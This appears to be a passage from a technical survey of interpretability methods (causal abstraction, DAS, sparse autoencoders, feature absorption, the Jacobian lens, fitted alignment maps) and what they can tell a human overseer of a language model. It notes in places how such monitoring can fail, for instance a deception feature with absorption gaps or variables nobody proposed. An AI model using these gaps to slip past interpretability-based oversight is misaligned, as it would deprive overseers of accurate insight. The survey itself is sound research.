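*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with a track for locating causal variables in several language models. An entrant submits a map from a model's activations to new coordinates, the inverse of that map, and a list of the coordinates that supposedly hold a given variable. The benchmark then runs interchange interventions on test inputs that the entrant hasn't seen.

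One of the variables is the carried 1 in two-digit addition. In "17+25", the ones digits add up to 12, so a 1 carries over and the answer is 42. In "30+47", there is no carry. If the submitted coordinates encode the carry, copying their values from the second sum into the first should make the network answer 32.

The table shows the IIA for Llama-3.1 8B in percent, averaged over layers. Every method except DAS and the whole-vector swap learns which coordinates to swap from a fixed set. The coordinates are either single units or features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model that learns its features without any hypothesis about the task.

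| Variable | DAS | Selected units | Selected SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer, simple multiple choice | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| Position of the right answer, school science questions | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| Continent of a city | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
| Country of a city | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
| Carried 1 in addition | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

DAS does best in every row, which doesn't surprise Mueller and colleagues, because only DAS uses the high-level model to construct its coordinates. Llama-3.1 gets 96% of the additions right, but even in the best layer DAS reaches only 65% for the carry (last row), and on Gemma-2 2B every method is at chance. The benchmark results don't show whether these networks add without a carry variable or store it in a form that no rotation can isolate.

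Later entrants tried more flexible maps in two extensions of DAS that add non-linear functions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that both raised the average score for a city's country in Llama-3.1 from 58% to 70%. The simpler one scored 53% on the carry, no better than plain DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough map might learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the network, and they ask for further controls.

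Other work automates choices that researchers used to make by hand. A language model processes text in pieces called tokens and keeps separate activations for each token, so the search must also choose a position in the text. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to pick the position and construct the coordinates, and reported the best results up to then on the city task with Llama3-8B. They share the worry that such a powerful search might put information into the network.

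Researchers were still using the basic method in 2026. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses Boundless DAS to study how language models keep to the right pronoun. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) limits each variable to one coordinate, which gives the search much less freedom to find an accidental fit.

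### Different models for different inputs

Many of the scores above are close to neither 100% nor chance. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether an IIA of 70% could mean that the description is mostly right or that it is completely misleading. They propose that a network can be at different stages of a computation on different inputs, and that each input should get the high-level model that fits it.

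GPT-2 small was trained to add three numbers X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. Each high-level model proposed to explain it has one inner variable, such as X alone or the partial sum X + Y. In the first four layers, the three numbers are still separate. By layer 11, only the full sum remains. Between these layers, no single model fits well except a trivial one whose inner variable is the full sum. This model scores 100% in every layer because it doesn't describe how the network reaches its answer.

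An earlier paper, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), dealt with partial success by searching for the largest set of inputs in which every swap between two inputs worked. Pîslar and colleagues consider this too rigid, since one failed swap can exclude an input. Their procedure lets the user set a minimum IIA. For each high-level model, it collects as many inputs as it can while keeping the IIA, averaged over swaps among them, above the minimum. It assigns the largest collection to its model, then repeats with the remaining inputs. Inputs that no other model can handle go to the trivial model. The strength of the description is the share of inputs assigned to a non-trivial model.

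The second task was evaluating logical formulas with 64 possible inputs. With a required IIA of 100%, no single model covered more than half of the inputs, but one combination covered 75% and another 88%. With a required IIA of 80%, all the single models and combinations covered every input.

Some gain was inevitable, because the procedure starts with the best single model and can only add to its coverage. The procedure also produces only a list of inputs for each model, with no rule for assigning new inputs. In these toy tasks the lists cover every possible input, but an overseer of a real system would need to know which model applies to an untested input.

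### Building the variables in during training

A developer can also train a network to contain the chosen variables instead of searching for them in a finished one. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) call this interchange intervention training in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. It came before DAS and minimises the same kind of sum. DAS adjusts the map while holding the network fixed, whereas interchange intervention training assigns each variable to specific units in advance and adjusts the network's weights.

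The smallest example is a network that outputs True only when both of its inputs are 1. Each of its two middle units should hold one input, but is also slightly affected by the other. The network adds the two units' values and outputs True if the total is above 1. It classifies all four inputs correctly, but its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps that give the answer the high-level model predicts, is only 81.25%. For example, when the base input is (0, 1) and the first unit's value is replaced with its value from the source input (1, 0), the total is 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95, so the network outputs False where the high-level model predicts True. A single training step raised the weights slightly and lowered the threshold, after which all 32 swaps gave the predicted answer.

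Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero over all pairs of inputs, the high-level model is a true abstraction of the network. They also tested the method on larger tasks. In one, the network sees four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three it should name. The high-level model has a variable for each digit. On this task and two language tasks, they report that networks trained with the method generalised better than networks trained with the same high-level model in two other ways, and that their internal workings matched the high-level model more closely.

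This could give an overseer a network whose variables she already understands. But the proof requires checking every pair of inputs, and realistic tasks have far too many. Someone also has to choose which part of the network will hold each variable. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses the method to forecast blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes, notes that this choice can affect the results.

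### Variables that nobody has proposed

All these methods can confirm or reject variables that a person has proposed, but they don't produce new ones. Wu and colleagues give two reasons why a failed search doesn't show that a network lacks causal structure: the network may store a variable in a way that a rotation can't isolate, or the researchers may not have thought of the right high-level model. Pîslar and colleagues add that infinitely many algorithms solve any given task, so nobody can try them all.

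Candidate variables can come from a surrogate, a simpler stand-in for the language model, as well as from intuition. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) used a surrogate to identify the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units as candidates, then used DAS to test whether the language model itself relied on them. This makes the guessing more systematic, but the surrogate can only yield the kinds of variables its designers allowed for.

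The variables that matter most to an overseer may be ones nobody proposed. In Alpaca, each boundary variable took up 5 to 10% of the layer's coordinates, so the swaps left at least four fifths of the layer untouched. Suppose Alpaca also output "yes" for any price whenever the prompt named a particular shop. Both boundary models could still score highly, because none of the test prompts would mention the shop. The search would find a variable for the shop's name only if someone had suspected that the name mattered and included it in a high-level model.

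## Does a network have natural units of its own?

Researchers can also start from the activations, look for patterns that recur across many inputs, and then work out what each pattern means, rather than proposing variables first and searching for them. If this always produced the same list of units, that list would be an obvious place to start when choosing a level of explanation for an overseer.

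A single unit can respond to several unrelated things, so single units may not be the natural parts researchers first hoped they were. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a unit in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They suspect that networks represent more features than they have units by giving each feature its own combination of units. If so, a feature is a direction in the activations, and the task is to find those directions.

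### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It turns an activation vector *x* into a list of feature strengths *f(x)*, and then tries to rebuild *x* from that list:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

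$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\,S(f(x)).$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding *x*. The second is a penalty for using many features at once, often the sum of their strengths, and λ sets its weight. Some versions instead keep only the strongest few features. Either way, most strengths are zero on any one input. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 features on one layer of GPT-2 small. On average, only 35 to 44 features were active at a time.

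After training, a person or a language model reads the passages on which a feature is active and gives it a name.

### A larger dictionary gives finer features

Researchers fix the number of features, called the dictionary size, before training. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on the same layer of 512 units. With 512 features, one was active on base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. With 4,096 features, three were active on base64, and they responded mainly to letters, to digits, and to base64 that encodes readable text. With 16,384 features, many more were. The division of one feature into several as the dictionary grows is called feature splitting.

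The third of those features surprised the researchers. No one writing a high-level model by hand would have included a variable for base64 that encodes readable text, so an SAE can supply candidate variables that a search like DAS would not have tested.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features", which smaller dictionaries summarise. Choosing a dictionary size would then be like choosing the scale of a map. As evidence, they compared two networks that differed only in their random starting points and data order. The median feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the other network, compared with 0.46 for single units. In the GPT-2 experiments, 94% of features had a close counterpart in another SAE of the same size. But these comparisons hold the dictionary size fixed, so they provide little evidence about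 whether any size is the right one.

### Broad features with holes

Broad features often don't cover everything their names suggest, which means that small dictionaries are not just summaries of larger ones. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found this in *A is for Absorption*, which studied SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, using the task of naming a word's first letter. One feature looked like "starts with S" and picked out such words fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect. But it didn't activate on the word "short", where a narrower feature for that word was active instead.

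The narrow feature had replaced the broad one in representing that "short" starts with S, which the researchers call feature absorption. When they removed the narrow feature, the model became much worse at naming the word's first letter. Removing only the part of the feature that did not point in the "starts with S" direction had no significant effect.

The sparsity penalty explains why a "starts with S" feature can be inactive on a word that starts with S. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have directions *s* and *t*, at right angles and of length 1, and the activation on "short" is *s* + *t*. With a feature for each direction, the SAE needs both at strength 1, so the penalty is 2λ. If the "short" feature instead points along *s* + *t*, it can reconstruct the activation by itself at strength 1.41. The "starts with S" feature then stays inactive, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ. Both reconstructions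 are perfect, so the second dictionary has the lower training loss.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in an artificial setting where they knew the true features. An SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently. But when one feature could occur only alongside a broader one, the SAE's version of the broader feature did not activate if the narrower one was present.

"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language-model SAE it tested, including hundreds released by others, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Its measure probably undercounts, because it ignores cases where the broad feature is only weakened or where several narrow features together replace it. The paper treats splitting as less of a problem, since the pieces are still easy to identify. Absorption can leave a feature that appears to track deception across dozens of examples but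 fails to activate on one particular kind. An overseer who relied on that feature to detect deception would not know about the gap, and training a larger dictionary to get more detail could widen it.

### Is there a single correct grain?

Leask and colleagues tested the idea of "true features". They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (no unit is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

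Stitching tests whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is complete by inserting features from a larger SAE into it. If the reconstruction error falls, the inserted feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, which is now counted twice. The outcome depends largely on how closely the inserted feature's direction matches the nearest one in the smaller SAE, so the test on GPT-2 used a similarity of 0.7 as the dividing line, where 1 means the same direction.

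When the SAE with 1,536 features was compared with the one with 768, 657 of the larger SAE's features fell below the threshold. One of these, which was active on the phrase "make sure", had no counterpart in the smaller SAE. Adding all the features below the threshold to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. The researchers doubled the number of features four times, up to 12,288, and found new features each time. They saw the same pattern with two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

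Most of the other features in the larger SAE were finer versions of features in the smaller one, but some closely matched several of the smaller SAE's features at once. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can have six features, one for each colour and shape, and needs two of them to describe a blue square. A larger SAE can have nine features, one for each combination, and needs only one. The sparsity penalty favours the larger set, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

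To test whether features are atomic, the researchers took the 49,152 feature directions of a large SAE and trained another SAE on them, which they call a meta-SAE. It had 2,304 features and used about four to rebuild each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, space, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The parts explained 55% of the variance in the directions. To check whether the parts made sense, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a feature's parts and had it pick the feature from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

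So the small dictionaries leave things out and the large ones contain compounds, which is good evidence against a single correct dictionary size, at least for the two models tested. It is weaker evidence about the networks themselves, because stitching measures how well an SAE rebuilds activations, and a meta-SAE uses only the geometry of the SAE's directions. Neither shows whether GPT-2 uses "Einstein" as one unit or as a bundle of parts, and 45% of the variance in the directions remains unexplained. Leask and colleagues say they don't know whether canonical units exist.

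They advise trying several dictionary sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. They also tested how well the best single feature could classify text on eight datasets, for tasks such as identifying the sentiment of a review. Accuracy didn't change consistently with dictionary size, and the pattern differed between datasets. Someone choosing a dictionary for an overseer therefore needs to know the overseer's question first.

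### Nested dictionaries

An SAE can also be trained at several sizes together. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, name their method after Russian nesting dolls. The first 2,048 features must rebuild the activations on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. Apart from a small auxiliary term, training minimises

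$$\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\|x-\hat{x}_m\|^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first *m* features and $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of sizes.

This removes most of the advantage of absorption. Suppose "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 features and the feature for "short" comes later. If "starts with S" did not activate on the word "short", the smallest dictionary would contain no feature to replace it, and its error would rise.

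In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 features had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". With 1,000 features, this feature no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own feature. A nested SAE with 25,000 features had both a feature for "Lily" and one for female names that made no exception for "Lily". The results below are for Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active features.

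| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Nested SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate, first-letter task | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance of the activations explained | 72% | 70% |
| Relative training time | 1 | about 1.5 |

The drawbacks are small relative to the benefits. But the evidence on absorption comes mainly from spelling, which is an easy kind of hierarchy to check. *Tree SAE* (2026), another attempt to learn feature hierarchies, still used the same first-letter tests. Bussmann and colleagues also tested their method on models trained only to play chess or Othello, where researchers know in advance which facts about the board matter. It showed no clear gain over other SAEs, and did somewhat worse when many features were active. They think the small size of the chess model may partly explain this.

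The levels in a nested dictionary are also chosen by researchers rather than found in the network. The researchers here used five sizes. Absorption was worse with three and slightly better with ten, but with ten the features were harder to interpret and the reconstructions less useful to the model. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nested training doesn't guarantee the same important features from one run to the next. Nested dictionaries do let an overseer move between coarse and fine descriptions without a new SAE, and with much less risk that a coarse feature fails to activate on cases it should cover.

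### Grouping features into supernodes

Even a good dictionary leaves too many features to read. An attribution graph describes one run of a model on one prompt. Its nodes include the active features, and its arrows estimate how much each feature contributed to later ones and to the output. To make such a graph readable, researchers have manually merged features that seem to play the same role into supernodes. In doing so, the analyst chooses the level of abstraction anew for each set of examples.

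*ADAG* (2026) automates the grouping of features into supernodes. It observes that earlier work did this entirely by hand, so no one had established what makes a good supernode. It compares two features by what contributes to them and by what they contribute to, sets any negative similarity to zero, and takes the harmonic mean of the two similarities. If the first is 0.9 and the second is negative, the second becomes 0 and so does the harmonic mean, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.45. Features that respond to the same things but push the output in opposite directions therefore stay apart.

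A second approach uses a language model to group the features. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), GPT-5 mini groups the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches of 50, and refines the result. It is instructed to use names of under five words in everyday vocabulary and to separate a feature for a concept from one that makes the network say the word. It is also instructed to leave weak features ungrouped, along with grammatical patterns that aren't central to the prompt.

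These instructions suit a reader who wants the gist of a prompt. They suit an overseer less well if she suspects that the model's answer depends on how a request is phrased, because the features she needs might be among the ungrouped ones. A supernode is also a high-level variable in the sense used earlier, and a plausible name doesn't show that its members act together. An interchange intervention on the whole group could test whether they do.

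### Splitting the weights, or looking for modules

SAEs describe activations, which depend on the inputs as well as the network. Parameter decomposition instead looks for simple components that add up to the network's full set of weights and of which only a few matter for any one input.

The first layer of the thirteen-variable network compares a with b and c with d. Its weights divide equally well into two components, one per comparison, or four, one per unit. With two components, each matters only when its pair differs. On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, for example, deleting all the weights from a and b changes nothing, because the units they feed would be zero anyway. With four, one component matters only when a is larger than b, another only when b is larger, and likewise for c and d. Both divisions use the same number of components on every input, so counting components can't decide whether the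 network's natural units are "a differs from b" or the two separate directions of difference. The choice would depend on how one measures simplicity.

A search for modules groups units that have many connections among themselves and few to the rest. In the small network, one module could hold a, b and the three units that depend only on them, a second could do the same for c and d, and a third could hold the remaining units and the output. This grouping puts 14 of the network's 24 non-zero connections inside a module. Jenner wanted more coarse maps of this kind. But a single module containing everything would keep all 24 connections inside, so the search also needs a rule for how many modules to allow. Modules made of whole units also can't isolate a variable that shares its units with others.

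### What a model can put into words

A language model already has one vocabulary that no interpretability researcher chose, which is the list of tokens it can output. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use it to look for a level of description inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, computes for each layer ℓ the average

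$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The derivative measures how much a small change to the activation at layer ℓ and position *t* in the text would change the final layer at the same or a later position *t′*. $J_\ell$ is the average of this derivative over many positions in 1,000 prompts. Combining $J_\ell$ with the matrix that turns the final layer into token scores gives one direction per token. Moving the activation along the direction for "soccer" makes the model more likely, in an average context, to produce that word now or later. Averaging picks out what the model could say in a suitable context, as well as what it is about to say.

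Only a few of these directions are strongly active at once, usually no more than 25. The researchers approximate each activation as a sum of those few directions and call the set of all such sums the J-space. The part of an activation that lies in the J-space never accounts for more than 10% of its variance.

The J-space part of the model's activations is small, but it largely determines what the model reports. Asked to think of a sport and name it, the model answered "Soccer". When the researchers exchanged the amounts of "Soccer" and "Rugby" in its activations and left the rest alone, it answered "Rugby". To test whether other parts of the activations could do the same, they split the model's representation of each concept into a J-space part, with a median of 6 to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. They scaled both to the same size and swapped one or the other. Swapping the J-space part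 put the new answer among the model's top five on 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so on 5%. When they also held the relevant J-space values fixed, swapping the remainder had no effect.

The J-space also holds intermediate results that never appear in the output. In one example, the model was asked to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". With the J-space suppressed, the model could still write fluently and parse its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

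This is better evidence for a natural level than a readable dictionary is, because the researchers changed the model's internal state and observed the effect on its answers. They acknowledge that some of the result follows from picking the directions for their effect on output, but the link to silent reasoning does not follow in the same way. The boundary of the J-space is also partly a choice. The researchers call the limit on active directions somewhat arbitrary, the basic lens covers only single-token concepts, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

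An overseer who saw only the J-space would also miss things the model uses. In one experiment, the model read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When asked for the next word, it correctly gave "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared among the lens's top readings. When the model was asked what part of speech the next word would be, words for "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. The model used the property both times, but the lens's top readings included it only when the question asked about it.

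## How can a real abstraction be told from a fitted one?

A flexible enough alignment map may compute a variable itself instead of finding it in the network. The thirteen-variable network is small enough to show how such a map can get a perfect score.

### A map that repeats the network's computation

Write *p* for the distance |a − b| and *q* for |c − d|. The four units of the second hidden layer hold

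$$v_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(p-q),\quad v_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(q-p),\quad v_3=p,\quad v_4=q.$$

At this layer the network has already compared the two pairs. On inputs of 0 and 1, the first two units are both zero exactly when the pairs agree. An alternative hypothesis is that the layer still holds [a=b] as a separate variable, which the network compares with [c=d] later. Under this hypothesis, copying $v_3$ from the source to the base gives the predicted answer on only 160 of the 256 base-source pairs.

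A rotation can't save the claim. After any linear change of coordinates, the sum that reaches the output unit is one amount from the base plus another from the source, and a total of zero or less means True. Pick a base where [c=d] is true and one where it is false, and call their amounts $r_T$ and $r_F$. Pick two sources in the same way for [a=b], with amounts $g_T$ and $g_F$. The high-level model then requires

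$$r_T+g_T\le 0,\quad r_T+g_F>0,\quad r_F+g_T>0,\quad r_F+g_F\le 0.$$

The first pair of conditions implies $g_F > g_T$, and the other pair implies $g_F < g_T$. At least one of every four such swaps must therefore fail, so no linear map can score above 75%.

A non-linear map can score 100%:

$$\phi(v_1,v_2,v_3,v_4)=\big(v_1-\mathrm{ReLU}(v_3-v_4),\ v_2-\mathrm{ReLU}(v_4-v_3),\ v_3,\ v_4\big).$$

This map is invertible because it leaves $v_3$ and $v_4$ unchanged, so the subtracted amounts can be computed from them and added back. Its first two coordinates are zero on every ordinary run. With (0, 1, 0, 0) as the base and (0, 0, 0, 1) as the source, the network answers False on both, and the high-level model predicts True after the swap. In the new coordinates, the two states are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Copying the source's third coordinate into the base gives four zeros, which convert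 back to four zeros in the network, and the network answers True, as predicted. Its answer matches the high-level model's prediction on all 256 pairs.

The map succeeds because converting back means computing ReLU(v₃ − v₄) and ReLU(v₄ − v₃), the same comparison the second layer performs. An overseer who concluded from this result that the network had not yet compared the pairs would be wrong. If she overwrote v₃ relying on that conclusion, she would get an unexpected answer three times in eight.

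A map can perform computation that the network doesn't, but only on information present in the hidden activations. No map, however complicated, can find [a=c] in this network, because some inputs that differ in [a=c] produce identical hidden activations.

### The theorem

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that a suitable map exists almost everywhere. It considers swaps whose values all come from runs on real inputs, and shows that some alignment map gives any high-level model an IIA of 100% if five assumptions hold:

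1. The possible inputs form a list, even an endless one, as texts and digital images do.
2. Different inputs never produce the same state at any layer.
3. At every layer, and for every possible answer, some state leads the rest of the network to that answer.
4. The network has enough layers and units to give each high-level variable its own place in the right order, with a unit to spare in each layer.
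5. The network solves the task, so on ordinary runs it gives the same answers as the high-level model.

The small network breaks the second assumption, but large ones probably satisfy it. The paper proves that transformers, the standard design for language models, satisfy it with probability 1 at the start of training, if one ignores rounding. The third assumption can fail in theory when a model has a very large vocabulary, but it seems to hold in practice.

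The map in the proof is a lookup table. For example, a network might have a layer of two units and output True only when its two inputs are both 1. If the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 are numbered 1 to 4, the map can send the layer's state for each input to that input's number written twice, giving (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). Either coordinate alone then identifies the input, and therefore the value of any high-level variable.

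Copying the first coordinate from the source 10 into the base 01 gives (3, 2), which no ordinary run produces, so the map's builder can choose which network state it stands for. The builder picks a state that leads to the output the high-level model predicts. If the high-level variable is the first input, that output is True. If the variable is "the inputs are equal", and the model outputs True when they are equal and the first input is 1, that output is False. Twelve entries of this kind complete the table, and either model scores 100%.

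In a real network there may be infinitely many entries, but they can still be put in a list, while the states that lead to any given answer are too numerous to list. The builder can therefore give each entry its own state. The network contributes only states that differ between inputs and at least one state for each answer, and everything specific to the high-level model is in the map.

### Perfect scores from untrained networks

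Proving that such a map exists doesn't show that a search would find it. The researchers therefore trained three kinds of map: one that selects individual units, a linear map, and a reversible neural network. Each step of the reversible network adds a learned function of some coordinates to the others, much like the map above.

The first experiment used three-layer networks trained to solve the hierarchical equality task with more than 99% accuracy. With the reversible network as the map, the IIA of the two equalities was close to perfect in every layer. With linear maps, it fell substantially in the third layer, which could be taken to mean that the trained network no longer stores the equalities there. A claim about where a network stores a variable can thus depend on the map. In untrained networks with random weights, the most complex map still exceeded 80% IIA.

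IIA stayed around 50% with every map tested for one high-level model, whose inner variable was the identity of the first object. Further tests suggested that the hidden layers did contain the object's identity but that the reversible network was too small to exploit it. The claim that any high-level model can be fitted therefore holds for unlimited maps, but some models may still not fit when the map's size is limited.

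The other task was indirect object identification, in which a language model must supply the right name to complete a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The high-level model has one inner variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The researchers tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights, intervening at the middle layer. Only models with at least 160 million weights learned the task, but models of every size reached an IIA of 100% when their weights were random.

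The theorem doesn't cover these untrained models, since they don't solve the task, but its proof suggests why they pass. A swap between two different inputs can produce a combination that the map can assign to any state, so the network's own errors may not affect the score.

Simpler maps became sufficient as the model trained. A reversible network of eight layers scored almost perfectly throughout training, even though the largest model only began to solve the task at around step 3,000. Versions with one or two layers scored that well only later in training. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

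### Ways to constrain the map

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps. This assumes that the network stores the variable linearly, but some networks don't store everything that way. The paper cites recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, as an example. Linear maps can still handle some curved layouts. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and a rotation can isolate the plane that contains the circle if the search gives the variable two coordinates. Fitting is also still possible with linear maps, which sometimes scored higher than the language model's own accuracy. The linear search on Alpaca had found alignments even in a copy with random weights.

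Another remedy is to penalise the map's complexity. Researchers have already debated this for probes, small classifiers trained to read a variable from activations. A powerful probe can memorise the variable, so they proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or counting the bits needed to describe both the probe and its errors. Each proposal assumes a measure of simplicity by which the network's real code is simple. The paper finds no principled way to trade accuracy against complexity. This leaves the dilemma in its title, that linear maps may miss real variables while unrestricted maps find variables everywhere.

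Testing on new inputs detects a lookup table if the inputs are new in the right way. When the test sentences used names absent from the training sentences, the learned map failed and the IIA was low. But the maps did generalise to other held-out inputs, including those behind the scores above, so a random split of the data is too weak a test. Even a good split can't detect every fitted map. The map φ for the small network works for objects of any size because it contains a rule and not a table. A simplicity requirement does detect it, since no linear map can do the same job.

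An untrained network of the same design gives a baseline for how well the map can score by itself. The comparison is fair only if the map can distinguish inputs as easily from an untrained network's activations as from a trained one's, which isn't guaranteed. The trained Pythia models with 31 million and 70 million weights scored lower than their untrained versions, possibly because their activations had become too similar for the map to distinguish inputs. An overseer also learns nothing from the comparison when both networks score 100%.

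The researchers recommend deciding case by case. Their results show that a high IIA from a flexible map does not prove a mechanism. The results cast much less doubt on a linear map that scores well on new kinds of input and poorly on an untrained network, although even then, rival descriptions could still fit.

### How many explanations fit one network?

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple functions of yes-or-no inputs so that they could check every candidate explanation. They found that different parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, and that one such part could have several interpretations. They also found that several algorithms could pass the causal tests, and that one algorithm could fit several locations in the network.

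The thirteen-variable network shows all four on inputs of 0 and 1. Exactly four of the 256 subsets of its eight hidden units reproduce all sixteen answers when every other unit is held at zero. The smallest of these subsets leaves out $v_3$ and $v_4$.

The same units also fit two interpretations. The network answers True when both pairs match or neither does, which for inputs of zeros and ones happens exactly when the number of ones is even. On those inputs, "the first pair matches" and "the first pair contains an even number of ones" are the same variable in the same place, so both interpretations score 100%. They differ on (0, 2, 1, 1), where the number of ones is even but the network correctly answers False because only one pair matches.

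Several algorithms also pass. One has only the variable [a=b], one has both equalities, and one has four variables that indicate which object in each pair is larger. The variable [a=b] also fits two locations in the first layer: the first two units together, or only the direction of their sum, since the next layer uses only that sum.

Some of these rivals are compatible. A model with both equalities adds detail to the model with one, and the choice between them depends on which is more useful. But the equality and even-number readings contradict each other as soon as a third kind of object appears. More swaps on zeros and ones would not settle which is right, so the tester has to look for an input on which the two make different predictions.

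### Broken descriptions as a test of the tests

One way to test a validity score is to apply it where the right answer is known. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) assembles ten simulated systems that already have accepted high-level explanations. They include a gas of interacting particles described by gas laws, a population of predators and prey described by two equations, an adder described by its logic gates, a gene network, the MOS 6502 processor, and a transformer whose weights a compiler derived from a short sorting program.

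The researchers wrote the abstraction map for each system by hand, then broke the description, the system or the match between them. They replaced an "exclusive or" in the adder's description with an "or", raised the gas density to a point where the ideal gas law fails, linked the gene network's output to the wrong cells, and fixed one bit of the processor at zero.

The researchers scored sound and broken descriptions with more than thirty measures. Some compare only outputs, while others compare how outputs respond to inputs, the information in internal states, or the effects of interventions. To pass, a measure had to score at most 0.10 on a sound description and at least 0.15 on a broken one. The measures based on causal abstraction were best at separating sound descriptions from broken ones and applied to the most systems. The researchers chose the thresholds after seeing the scores,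 so the exact pass rates deserve less weight than the ranking.

Six small experiments then isolated specific defects. The table compares IIA with the researchers' measure, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE), in versions with and without a test of the variables the description omits.

| Defect | IIA | CAE without omitted variables | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| An omitted variable scales the output | Missed | Missed | Caught |
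| An omitted backup path can set the output | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| An inner variable is wrong, and a later rule compensates | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| The description includes an effect that doesn't exist | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| A rule is wrong for a value that no input produces | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| The description leaves out a real effect of an inner variable | Missed | Caught | Caught |

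In the compensation experiment, the system computes *m* = 2*x* and then *z* = *m* + 3. The broken description has *m* = 3*x* and *z* = ⅔*m* + 3, so both give *z* = 2*x* + 3. IIA doesn't detect the error because it compares only the final answers, and copying *m* from another run changes *z* in the same way in both. Setting *m* to 6 reveals the error, because *z* becomes 9 in the system and 7 in the description.

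In the backup-path experiment's description of the system, *x* sets *m*, *m* sets *y*, and two other variables, *a* and *b*, have no effect. In the actual system, *y* is also 1 whenever *a* and *b* differ. They never differ on an ordinary run, so only someone who overwrites them will see the effect.

Two of the IIA results don't fit the earlier definition of swaps. Those swaps copy only values that real inputs produce, so they should miss a rule that is wrong for a value no input produces. They should also catch a missing effect, because the swap would change the system's output but not the description's. The benchmark's version of IIA therefore seems to work differently, and the IIA column is weaker evidence than the other two.

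### The Causal Abstraction Error

The CAE has the same form as the general error formula for approximate abstraction. In the notation used there,

$$\mathrm{CAE}=\mathbb{E}_{i,u}\Big[D\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}(Y),\ \tau_Y(\mathcal{L}_i(u))\big)\Big].$$

*i* is a random intervention on the low-level model, *u* is background randomness, and *Y* is the set of high-level variables to compare, which can include inner ones. *D* measures how far the high-level model's prediction is from the abstracted result. A CAE of zero means the prediction matched the abstracted result under every sampled intervention.

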